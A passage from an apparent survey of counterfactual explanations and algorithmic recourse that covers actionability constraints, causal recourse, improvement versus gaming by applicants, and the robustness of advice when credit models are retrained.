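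For molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, an arbitrary edit often produces something that can't exist, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. MEG avoids this by allowing only edits that obey the rules of chemical bonding. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that adds or removes atoms and bonds step by step, rewarding it more when the model's prediction moves towards the desired one and when the molecule stays similar to the original. A chemist can then see, for example, which part of a molecule makes a model predict that it is toxic. But a molecule that obeys the bonding rules may still be unstable or impossible to make.

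Results from separate papers are hard to compare when each uses its own graphs and measures. Prado-Romero and colleagues therefore put most of the fourteen methods in their survey into one software library, GRETEL, and tested them against each other. They also extended the definition of a counterfactual to models with more than two classes and suggested ways to protect privacy, since a counterfactual graph can reveal connections between real people.

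### Which measures carry over

Validity works as it does for tables, because a program can always run the model again. Most of the other properties need new measures:

| Property | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Similarity of a network's features, such as those for recognising faces | Edit distance, or similarity of meaning according to a language model | Number of nodes and edges added or removed |
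| Sparsity | Attributes or regions changed | Words changed | Usually the same as proximity |
| Plausibility | FID, split FID | Fluency | Rules of the domain, such as chemical bonding |
| Diversity | Average perceptual difference between counterfactuals | Differences in wording or meaning | Differences in which edges change |

Many of these measures depend on a second neural network, which has its own flaws. For example, the network that counted changed attributes for DiME was trained on the same celebrity photos as the classifier. If it associates smiling with another attribute, it may count that attribute as changed when only the mouth has moved. High diversity scores can also be misleading, because they may include irrelevant changes. DiME scored 0.21 and MaskDiME 0.04, but Guo and colleagues attribute part of DiME's score to changes in irrelevant backgrounds.

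Actionability hardly matters for a photo, since few people need advice on how to change the label a classifier gives it. It matters a great deal when a language model rejects a job application. A counterfactual that changes "two years of experience" to "five years of experience" edits only one word, but the applicant would need three more years of work to act on it.

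## Making the recommended changes achievable

"Income 44" specifies a value in the bank's records but not how the applicant could earn the money. They could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs, and each would affect the rest of the application differently.

### Telling the explainer what people can change

A dataset with one row per customer doesn't show what people can change. To keep counterfactuals actionable, someone has to write the rules, usually one feature at a time:

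| Rule | Example | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Country of birth | None |
| One-way | Age, highest degree | Increases only |
| Range | Income | Up to 8 more |
| Whole steps | Number of credit cards | From 5 to 4, but not to 0.5 |
| Conditional | Applying for credit | Only with a permanent visa |

A lender shouldn't ask people to change certain features, even if they can change them. Ustun and colleagues give marital status as an example, but DiCE and T-CREx have both produced counterfactuals that require an unmarried person to marry.

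The program also needs a cost for each change. Ustun and colleagues base theirs on percentiles. To advise one person, they add up, over all changed features,

log[(1 − Q(old value)) / (1 − Q(new value))]

where Q is the share of people at or below a value. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs 0.69, on the assumption that progress gets harder near the top.

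Such defaults describe people in general. In the loan example, "income +14" was the smallest change, at a scaled distance of 1.40. But this applicant may find income twice as hard to change as the scale assumes, and may be unable to wait years for the loan. The distance for the income change then doubles to 2.80, and repaying 7 of debt, at 1.75, becomes the better advice.

### Who is left without recourse

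Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired decision from a fixed model by changing actionable features. Whether a person has recourse doesn't depend on whether anyone explains the decision to them. If a linear model uses only features that everyone can change freely, and approves at least some cases, everyone has recourse. But a single immutable feature can leave some people without it. Suppose a bank gives one point each for savings, a permanent job and a guarantor, subtracts two for any past default, and requires three points to approve a loan. Anyone who has ever defaulted can get at most one point, so they can't get the loan whatever they change.

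Ustun and colleagues tested how ordinary modelling choices affect recourse. They trained logistic regression models to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card customers, using a penalty that, when increased, reduces the number of features a model relies on. They allowed changes only to customers' spending, payments and education, which could only increase, and ran their exact solver on every customer with an unfavourable prediction.

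With a weak penalty, every refused customer had recourse, meaning some way to get approved. With stronger penalties, the models used fewer changeable features and some customers had no recourse, although the error rate barely changed. The audit also measured the largest percentile shift that customers with recourse had to make in any feature. The median rose from 20 percentiles to 39 at the strongest penalties.

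The solver also helped Ustun and colleagues trace the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a customer had *ever* defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.

In another experiment, they trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and a second on the same data without the 14,380 borrowers under 35. They set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The permitted actions were the same for both, so the difference came from the training data.

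The second experiment treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependants. One of the resulting changes for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This satisfied all of the solver's constraints because none of them ruled out additional late payments.

### Why changing a feature is not an action

Better rules would fix that example, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that there is a more basic problem. People change features indirectly, by taking actions, and one action can change several features at once.

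If the loan applicant moves to a job that pays 44, their years in the job fall from 2 to 0. Their score is then only 2.4, so the bank refuses them again. If they stay and get a raise after a year, their years in the job rise to 3, and an income of 41 is enough. An income of 44 is therefore the wrong target in both cases, since the applicant needs more than that after changing jobs and less after waiting a year.

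An applicant advised only about income may not know that the bank also looks at years in the job. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own lists of changes. They suggest also listing the features that must stay the same, or recommending a larger change that leaves some margin for accidents.

Barocas and colleagues raise several further difficulties:

- Time matters. If a raise takes six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the job would also get the loan approved, the applicant may as well just wait. Someone who needs credit now and has a job offer is in the opposite position.
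- Lenders' scales differ. A year in the job may count as much as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, so the two give different advice to the same person.
- Advice can conflict with the rest of someone's life. A person who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay put to please a credit model.
- People can overshoot. A model may favour applicants with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so that someone who follows the advice for too long loses the benefit.
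- Loans come with interest rates. Advice on how to get an expensive loan may be no help to someone who would accept only a cheap one.

A lender has to guess which changes are feasible for each applicant. It could guess better if it knew about their health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to give them more control. The lender can offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but these still don't show how changing one feature would affect the others.

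Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possibility. Their search method doesn't do this, since it has no information about how income and career are related.

### Computing what an action would do

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) propose using a structural causal model to recommend actions instead of feature values. Each variable in the model has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and an unobserved factor, which stands for everything else that affects it. An action is an intervention that replaces one or more of these equations with values the person chooses.

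For the loan, suppose that

income = typical pay for the job + u

years in job = time since starting the job

and that debt doesn't depend on the job. Here u is whatever makes this applicant earn more or less than is typical, such as skill. To find out what a new job would do, the program works in three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. The applicant's current job typically pays 28 and they earn 30, so u = 2.
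2. Apply the action. The applicant starts a job today that typically pays 42.
3. Predict the result. Income becomes 42 + 2 = 44, years in the job become 0, and debt stays at 10. The score is 4.4 − 2.0 + 0 = 2.4, so the bank refuses.

To pass, the applicant needs an income of 50, which means finding a job that typically pays 48.

The explainer then looks for the lowest-effort action whose predicted result gets approved. This changes what counts as a small change. On the scaled distance, the job change is 2.67 from the original case, and 0.67 of that comes from the two lost years. A measure of effort leaves out the 0.67 because losing those years takes no effort.

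Side effects can also help. In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank needs their salary plus five times their balance to reach $225,000. With everything else held constant, they need either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because it also raises the balance to $28,000.

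Karimi and colleagues prove that the best action found this way never takes more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual, provided that the causal model is correct and both actions are permitted. This is because the causal search can return the same action if no easier one works.

Karimi and colleagues measured how much effort their causal method saves, using German credit data with four features. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the ordinary counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, following the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort for a logistic regression model and 65% more for a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations from the data and then used the same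 equations to predict the results, so the savings depend on the equations being right, which the experiment didn't test.

#### Features that change without anyone acting on them

A causal model also distinguishes mutable features from actionable ones, which simple rules treat as the same. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because nobody can set it directly but it changes when a person pays off debts. An explainer that marks the score as fixed would not account for this effect, while one that marks it as actionable might recommend "raise your credit score" without explaining how.

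The model should also distinguish actions that override a variable's usual causes from those that add to them. A farm that builds a climate-controlled greenhouse sets the temperature regardless of altitude, while a diabetic who injects insulin adds to whatever insulin their body already makes. Karimi and colleagues give a separate formula for each type of action, and the designer has to choose between them before the search.

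The basic method does not easily handle a job change, because it alters two features at once, and such actions were left to later work. The loan example avoids this problem by including the job as a variable, although the bank's model never uses it. A designer would have to add a similar variable for each important action.

### When nobody knows the causal equations

The loan calculation assumed that the applicant would keep their extra 2 of income at a new employer. If the extra came from seniority at their old employer, a job that typically pays 48 would pay them only 48. Their score would then be 2.8, and the bank would refuse them after they had already changed jobs. The bank can't tell from a single year of records which assumption is right.

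Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but they argue that this is a problem for anyone who recommends actions. Ordinary counterfactuals also make the causal assumption that features don't affect each other or that people can hold the others constant without effort. That assumption is clearly wrong in the loan example. The argument is a fair reply to people who use ordinary counterfactuals as advice, though it doesn't make the causal equations any easier to find.

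One compromise is to require less causal knowledge and accept a weaker guarantee. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. That later work also introduced a probabilistic method that needs only the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and finds actions that succeed with high probability.

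Suppose the bank knows that jobs affect income but can't infer this applicant's u. It knows only that incomes within a job follow a bell curve around the typical pay, with a standard deviation of 5. A job that typically pays 50 would then give the applicant a 50% chance of approval. For a 90% chance, they would need a job that typically pays 56.4, compared with the 48 that was enough when u was known.

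### Enforcing the rules that are known

Someone who can't write down every equation may still know some rules, such as that getting a degree takes time. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, combine such rules with causal links that a program discovers in the data. FCx uses a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactuals and handles three kinds of constraint differently:

- It copies immutable features, such as race, straight from the original case.
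- It penalises violations of expert rules. One version has the rule that age can't fall, and another also requires age to rise if education does.
- It runs a causal discovery algorithm, which tests which features remain related after accounting for others. During training, it then penalises linked features that don't vary together and unlinked features that do.

Markou and colleagues' results don't support their claim that FCx guarantees feasibility. All of its counterfactuals were valid, but only 75% to 95% satisfied the expert rule, depending on the dataset and the version of FCx. On one census dataset, about a quarter of the counterfactuals made the person younger. Some of these decreases in age may have been tiny, since autoencoders rarely reproduce a number exactly.

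These scores were still better than those of the most similar earlier method, which satisfied the age rule 65% of the time on the same data. But a penalty only makes violations less likely, while a program can enforce "age can't fall" completely by rejecting any candidate that breaks it, much as FCx keeps immutable features fixed by copying their values. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a person could make the changes, because FCx changed more than four of the nine features on average in this dataset.

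The discovered links are a weak substitute for causal equations. FCx measures how features vary together by their covariance, which has no direction and so can't show what an action would cause. As written, the penalty also favors counterfactuals in which linked features rise together. It would therefore discourage one in which taking a better-paid job reduces the applicant's years in their current job, even though the applicant needs to know about this side effect.

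#### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern order. For example, a patient may have heart surgery only after getting their blood pressure under control. Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025) study cases that consist of a sequence of activities in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*. In their example, an estate agency's model predicts that a rental negotiation will fail, and the agency wants to know which sequence would have led to success. The agency's procedures require an automatic check before any manual one.

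They write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "until" and "eventually". Here the rule is "no manual check until an automatic check". A program translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that show how each activity moves the case between them. An automatic check moves the case to a safe state, but if a manual check comes first, the case moves to a dead end.

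A genetic algorithm then alters the original sequence, which already obeys the rules. When it combines two candidates, it keeps the original activities that the rules mention and takes only the rest from the candidates. Buliga and colleagues offer two mutation strategies. The stricter one swaps only activities that no rule mentions. The other also allows any swap that leads to the same next state in the automaton. After an automatic check, for instance, every activity leads back to the safe state, so the algorithm can put any activity next.

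Buliga and colleagues prove that every sequence produced this way obeys the rules. A standard genetic algorithm that penalized violations in its score, instead of enforcing the rules as constraints, averaged 80% to 99% compliance.

The guarantee makes the counterfactuals less varied. On one set of loan application records, with rules covering half of the activity types, the stricter strategy changed an average of 1.1 activities per sequence, against 7.1 for the standard algorithm. Its diversity score was 0.11, against 0.61. The method also keeps the sequence length fixed, so it can replace an activity but can't add or remove one, and it doesn't handle numbers such as the size of the loan.

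A counterfactual can follow the procedure and still not be actionable for the customer. The customer can send documents, but only the agency can carry out a manual check. Before using such a method to advise customers, a designer would have to mark which activities customers can change.

### Getting approved without becoming a better borrower

Suppose a relative lends the applicant 7 to pay down the bank debt, and this loan doesn't appear in any records. The recorded debt falls to 3 and the bank approves the application, but the applicant still owes as much as before. Karimi and colleagues' suggestion that someone might raise their bank balance by borrowing from family has the same flaw.

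*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which means changing the model's decision, from improvement, which means changing the outcome the model is trying to predict. In its example, a hospital uses a model to admit visitors who are unlikely to have Covid. Taking cough drops may get someone admitted by hiding a symptom, but it doesn't make them less infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the risk. Ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal method require only acceptance, so they recommend whichever action takes less effort.

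König and colleagues include the true outcome in the causal model and look for the cheapest action a for which

P(good outcome after a | the person's original features) ≥ γ

where γ is the required confidence. Because hiding a symptom doesn't alter the outcome, the method recommends only actions on its causes. If the full equations are unknown, it estimates the probability for people who share the features that the action doesn't affect, such as everyone in the same postcode who gets vaccinated.

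Improvement usually leads to acceptance too. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the decision threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get accepted.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, two of them modelled on real applications. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more commits (recorded changes to code). Almost nobody who followed this advice became more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which reliably improved people's skill.

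The experiment shows what can happen when gaming is easy, but König and colleagues chose how easy to make it. Their cost function treats gaining one unit of experience as equal in effort to making 50,000 commits. On a dataset where every feature was a cause of the outcome, gaming was impossible, and the methods that aimed only for acceptance improved the outcome for 41% to 47% of people. Improvement was still unreliable because these methods recommended only enough change to push the predicted chance past 50%.

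Improving takes the applicant more effort than gaming the model, so the applicant and the lender may want different advice. König and colleagues argue that both gain from improvement, because any accurate model should predict a better outcome for an applicant who has really improved, even after retraining. Ustun and colleagues add that a person who gets a loan without becoming able to repay it may end up worse off. They suggest recommending only changes that are likely to affect repayment. A lender could instead remove features that are easy to game, but these are often good predictors, so the model would become less accurate.

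*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) expresses the same distinction with two linear equations. An action a changes the features and the true outcome separately:

x′ = x + Gₓᵀa and y′ = y + Gᵧᵀa

The matrix Gₓ contains each action's effects on the features, and Gᵧ contains its effects on the outcome. Cough drops would have a nonzero entry in Gₓ but a zero in Gᵧ. One version of the method looks for the action that takes the least effort and improves the *predicted* score by a set amount, so a method can require "improvement" without requiring a better outcome.

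Aiming for improvement also requires a definition of a better outcome. This is fairly clear for an infection or a missed repayment, but much less so in hiring, where people disagree about what makes a good employee. Improvement is also the wrong aim when the model is at fault. König and colleagues describe a model that turns a visitor away from an event because of a spurious link between Covid risk and the visitor's country of origin. Telling this person to get vaccinated would hide the problem. A counterfactual that changes only the country of origin is useless as a recommendation, but it would give the visitor grounds to contest the decision.

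## Keeping advice valid when models, inputs or data change

Suppose the refused loan applicant spends a year raising their income from 30 to 44. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model and the threshold rises from 3 to 3.2. The applicant now scores 3.0 and is refused again, because the new model requires an income of 46. Ferrario and Loi (2020) warn in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that such cases damage people's trust in the institutions that advised them.

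Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. The closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the decision boundary, so any retraining that lowers its score even slightly makes it invalid. If retraining is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, about half of the advice based on closest counterfactuals will fail.

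### Four things that can change

In their survey of robust counterfactuals, Jiang and colleagues sort 35 methods by the kind of change they guard against:

| What changes | In the loan example | Usual measure | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The bank retrains and raises the threshold | Share of counterfactuals still valid after retraining | 18 |
| The choice between equally accurate models | Another model, just as accurate, gives income less weight | Share still valid under the other models | 3 |
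| How the person carries out the advice | The raise brings the income to 43.8, not 44 | Share of slightly altered counterfactuals that fail (the invalidation rate) | 9 |
| The original case | A similar applicant earns 31 | Average distance between similar cases' counterfactuals | 5 |

The survey calls all four robustness, although the last one is stability and doesn't concern whether the advice works.

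**Equally accurate models.** Training often produces several models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions for some individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A counterfactual that is valid for one of these models may fail for another, as the test of NICE showed.

Multiplicity also matters before the bank has decided. If three of its five models reject an applicant and two approve, the bank has to choose a decision as well as an explanation. One method in the survey looks for the largest group of models that give the same decision and whose counterfactuals work for every model in the group. This group's decision may differ from the majority's.

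**Imprecise execution.** Few people can raise their income by exactly 14. Suppose the applicant's actual income is normally distributed around their target, with a standard deviation of 2. If they aim for the threshold of 44, they will fall short half the time. Aiming for 46.6 reduces that risk to 10% but increases the scaled distance from 1.40 to 1.66.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each value in the counterfactual must lie strictly inside a range, and the model must approve every combination of values from those ranges. A counterfactual with an income of 44 fails because any lower income leads to a refusal. One with an income of 46 passes because the bank approves anyone with an income above 45, a debt below 10.3 and more than 1.9 years in the job. Giving the applicant these ranges would also tell them how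 far they can miss the target and still be approved.

**Similar cases.** Suppose another bank approves anyone who earns at least 40 or owes at most 6. Two applicants each owe 10, and one earns 30.1 while the other earns 29.9. With the usual scaling, the first applicant's smallest change is to raise income (a distance of 0.99, against 1.00 for reducing debt), and the second's is to reduce debt (1.00, against 1.01 for raising income). They get completely different advice, although both answers are correct. An explainer that always returns the single closest counterfactual can't avoid such jumps. Leofante and Potyka, whose work the survey covers, therefore return a diverse set for each person, so that similar people's sets contain similar options.

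### Requiring validity for a whole set of models

For model changes, Artelt and colleagues write the robust version of the problem as

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = y′ for every model h in H

where y′ is the desired decision and H is the set of models the bank might plausibly use. Suppose the weight of income, now 0.1, may end up anywhere between 0.09 and 0.11. The counterfactual has to pass at the lowest weight:

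0.09 · income − 2.0 + 0.6 ≥ 3, so income ≥ 48.9

The scaled distance rises from 1.40 to 1.89, which equals the distance for staying in the job another 5.67 years with an income of 30. If the lowest possible weight were any smaller, staying in the job would become the closest option. Uncertainty about a single weight can therefore change which feature the applicant should work on and by how much.

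The result depends on how the designer chooses H. If H allows the weight to fall to 0.05, the required income is 88, which is useless as advice. If H is too small, the advice is easy to follow but may not remain valid after the next retraining.

### ROAR: preparing for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which turns this requirement into a loss:

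min over x′ of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change to them and Δ for the set of changes the designer considers plausible. The loss ℓ is high when the changed model refuses x′, and c is the cost to the applicant. ROAR works as follows:

1. Start with x′ equal to the original case.
2. Find the change in Δ that does the most damage to the current x′.
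3. Move x′ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss under that changed model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In the loan example, the worst model is always the one with an income weight of 0.09. In general, the worst model can change as x′ moves, so ROAR searches for it again at every step.

Upadhyay and colleagues trained a model on one version of a dataset, generated advice from it and checked that advice on a model trained on a second version. For the German credit data, the second version corrected coding errors. The two versions of the small-business loan data came from different periods, and the two versions of the student data came from two schools. The table compares ROAR with Wachter's method, with cost measured by L1 distance.

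| Data | Model | Wachter: valid before → after | Cost | ROAR: valid before → after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 100% → 54% | 1.02 | 100% → 94% | 3.13 |
| Business loans | Logistic regression | 100% → 31% | 3.57 | 99% → 98% | 3.14 |
| Students | Logistic regression | 98% → 29% | 8.37 | 100% → 67% | 10.88 |
| German credit | Neural network | 100% → 47% | 0.55 | 78% → 72% | 1.83 |
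| Business loans | Neural network | 100% → 52% | 3.78 | 98% → 97% | 4.90 |
| Students | Neural network | 100% → 48% | 10.09 | 100% → 97% | 21.05 |

ROAR's advice stayed valid much more often, usually at a higher cost, although its cost was slightly lower for logistic regression on business loans. In that case, Ustun and colleagues' exact solver found valid changes at a cost of 1.50, less than half the cost of those from Wachter's method, yet 69% of the advice from Wachter's method still failed. Larger changes help only if the extra change is in features that the model will still use after retraining.

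On the German credit data, 22% of ROAR's counterfactuals for the neural network were invalid from the start. For neural networks, ROAR uses LIME to fit a linear approximation around each case, which can be wrong. *RoCourseNet* (2022) criticises this step and instead trains the predictive model and the explainer together against simulated worst-case shifts in the data.

### Certificates, probabilities and stable regions

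ROAR gives no guarantee, because its search may miss the worst model. Certified methods prove that a counterfactual is valid for every model in a set. Suppose each weight in the loan model may change by up to 0.01. At an income of 46, the lowest possible score is

0.09 · 46 − 0.21 · 10 + 0.29 · 2 = 2.62

so the certificate fails. The program then tries higher incomes until the lowest score reaches 3, at an income of 50.2. In a neural network, the weights interact, so finding the lowest score usually takes an exact solver or a cautious estimate.

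*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with nine robust methods. Its example tests counterfactuals for a small network that classifies radar signals, allowing the network's weights to change by up to 0.005. Every counterfactual was valid for the original network. The closest ones had an average distance of 2.95, and none passed the certification test. The nearest real cases had an average distance of 5.76, and 51.6% passed. With RNCE, a certified method, 100% passed at an average distance of 6.03. The example did not include retraining, so it shows only how well the counterfactuals withstand small changes to the weights.

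Probabilistic methods test a sample of models instead. If the true chance of approval were only 90%, 32 randomly drawn models would all approve the counterfactual about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03), so unanimous approval is good evidence that the chance is higher. BetaRCE samples from the kinds of model the designer specifies, such as models retrained on resampled data. APΔS makes small random changes to the existing model's weights. It needs 1,378 samples to be 99.9% confident that the chance of approval is at least 99.5%.

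It is also possible to look for a place where the current model is consistently favourable. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, introduced RobX, which samples points around a candidate and computes

stability score = mean probability of approval − its standard deviation

A candidate whose neighbours average 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points scores 0.50. One whose neighbours average 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points scores 0.60 and is the safer choice. If a candidate scores too low, RobX moves it towards a real approved case that passes the test. RobX checks the neighbours because a complex model can give a high probability to a single point in an otherwise unfavourable region.

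### What happens after real retraining

Each of these methods was originally tested in a different way. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same changes. For each dataset, they took five small neural networks and made 200 altered versions of each, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. Seven kinds involved training a new network with different starting weights, resampled data, fewer cases, more cases, some wrong labels, different training settings or a different architecture. The eighth involved making small random changes to the existing weights.

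The table shows results for FICO's home-equity credit data, with a comparison column for breast cancer data. "Valid after" is the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid after a change, averaged over all eight kinds of change.

| Method | Valid before | Valid after | Distance | Valid after (breast cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 100% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| Wachter | 99.9% | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
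| ROAR | 93.0% | 92.7% | 0.48 | 94.9% |
| RBR (guards against shifts in the data) | 97.6% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 77.1% |
| Nearest approved case | 100% | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| BetaRCE | 100% | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | 100% | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100% | 100% | 1.37 | 100% |

On the credit data, only about half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid, as expected for points close to the decision boundary. The most reliable methods required about twice the distance. The strict version of RobX required much more distance than the moderate version, with almost no gain in validity. Returning a real approved case improved validity, but methods that moved only slightly further had considerably higher validity.

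On the credit data, APΔS returned the closest counterfactuals, and most of them survived. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived training from new starting weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit on weight changes by briefly updating each network with new data. This limit was about 0.0075 for breast cancer and 0.048 for credit, so APΔS allowed for much larger changes on the credit data.

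Raising the limit on weight changes doesn't solve this problem. When researchers based the limit on networks trained from different starting weights, it rose to between 0.62 and 0.96 on the two datasets they tried, and APΔS found no counterfactual for any test case. Two networks can make almost the same predictions with completely different weights, so the distance between their weights is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. RNCE's counterfactuals also mostly survived retraining, but its certificate doesn't guarantee this because it covers only small weight changes.

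A bank should therefore retrain its own model several times, in the ways it expects to retrain it in practice, and check whether its advice still works on the retrained models. The benchmark used only numerical features and let all of them change, so a bank whose customers can change only a few features may find it harder to produce robust advice.

### When the advice itself changes the model

Advice can also cause the model to change, if many people follow it and the provider retrains on their data. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone who followed it and would have been accepted by the old model.

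In one example, an employer's model favours programmers who have a master's degree, which improves their skill, or who are very active on GitHub, which only reflects it. If the employer advises people to be more active, many may use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model gives it zero weight. A safety margin doesn't help here, since no amount of activity is enough for the new model.

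Advising people to get a degree can also fail. In König and colleagues' example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts any group in which at least half are. The employer refuses only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and these people lack an unobserved quality, autonomy. Only 18% of them are qualified after getting a degree, but their data look the same as those of earlier graduates. If they make up 20% of the sample from which the new training data come, the share of qualified people among all graduates falls to 43%, and the new model refuses every graduate, including those who never needed advice.

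König and colleagues prove that this can't happen if neither the model nor the advice uses effects such as GitHub activity. If the model uses them, advice that changes only causes is still safe under some further assumptions, for example when unobserved influences add to the observed ones.

They also simulated retraining in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. With ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal method, the acceptance rate in the college setting fell by nearly 80% after retraining. With the improvement-focused method described in the previous section, the rate didn't fall in any setting. Like König and colleagues' earlier experiment, the simulations made effects easy to change, so they don't show how often advice will fail.

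### When following the advice leads to more mistakes

Even if the model stays the same, following the closest counterfactual can lead a bank to make more mistakes. Suppose the bank refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying. It wrongly refuses about 10 of them. If they follow the closest counterfactual, they move to the decision boundary, which for an accurate model is where the chance of repaying is 50%. The bank then approves all 100, and about 50 default if their chances of repaying have improved to 50%. If their records have improved but their chances of repaying are still 10%, about 90 default.

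Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that such advice always raises the error rate of the best possible classifier if anyone follows it. In an example with two overlapping groups of cases, the error rate rose from 10% to 31% when people really improved, and to 50% when they didn't. They also tested census and credit data, using a second model to simulate people's outcomes after the changes because the real ones were unknown. The error rate rose for most combinations of model and explainer, but fell in a few cases, such as from 15% to 5% for boosted trees with Wachter's method on the census data.

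The error rate is a narrow measure of harm, though. In the bank example, genuine improvement means that about 50 people who would otherwise have been refused a loan get one and repay it. Those who default may still be worse off. Advice that aims well past the boundary reduces the number of defaults. If it raised each person's true chance of repaying to 95%, only about 5 would default, fewer than the 10 mistakes without advice. A high score from the current model doesn't guarantee this, because the score may not match the true chance.

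The bank may also respond by raising its requirements. Suppose everyone can gain up to 1.4 points by following advice. With a threshold of 3, everyone who starts at 1.6 or above can get approved. If the bank raises the threshold to 4.4, only people who start at 3 or above can get approved, and they would have passed the old threshold without any advice. Someone who starts at 3.5 now has to gain 0.9 points for a loan they could have had immediately, and our applicant, who starts at 1.6, can no longer get one. Fokkema and colleagues show that this strategy can reduce defaults if people really improve. If they don't, the bank makes the same decisions as before and applicants have wasted their effort.

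Lenders also choose whom to advise. The Path to Apple Card programme gives only some rejected applicants personalised steps, such as paying bills on time and reducing debt. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) argues that a profit-seeking lender does best by advising only people with middling scores, and that such a lender may raise its requirements when advice becomes more effective.

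### Who should pay for the uncertainty

Robust advice sets a harder target than the current model requires, to guard against changes that may never happen. An applicant who aims for 48.9 will have earned 4.9 more than necessary if the model stays the same, and may have waited another year for the loan. Someone who can act within a month needs less protection than someone who needs three years. One method in Jiang and colleagues' survey therefore lets people set the invalidation rate they are willing to accept. The survey covers no study in which researchers asked people whether they would prefer an easier target or a safer one.

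Wachter and colleagues suggested instead that the provider promise the preferred outcome to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. The applicant could then aim for 44, and the bank would bear the risk that its next model would still reject the applicant. The bank is better able to bear that risk because it decides when to retrain and can spread the losses over many customers.

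*GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool for exploring loan advice, lets applicants record such a promise. The applicant can save a receipt with the date, their original data, the chosen plans and a code that identifies the model. The bank signs it digitally, so the applicant can later prove to a third party that the bank gave this advice. Obliging the bank to approve the loan would still require a contract.

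Ferrario and Loi suggest using the record of past counterfactuals when retraining. The bank could add them to the training data as approved cases, so that the new model is more likely to approve applicants who meet them. But these cases are artificial, and too many of them would distort the data. They would also train the model to predict that people with these features repay, when the bank has not yet seen whether they do.

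A promise is easiest to keep when the advice is likely to improve the outcome itself. An employer that promised interviews for GitHub activity would have to keep its promise even after everyone had learned to fake the activity. It would also have to limit how many people it promised an interview, whereas a bank can usually make one more loan.

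## Measuring explainers and choosing among them

A designer who knows which properties matter still has to choose among dozens of explainers, and the papers that introduce them don't help much. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), these papers generally show the new method beating earlier ones on selected metrics, and there are no clear guidelines on which metrics to use beyond checking validity. Benchmarks help by running many explainers on the same cases and models.

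### Four more metrics

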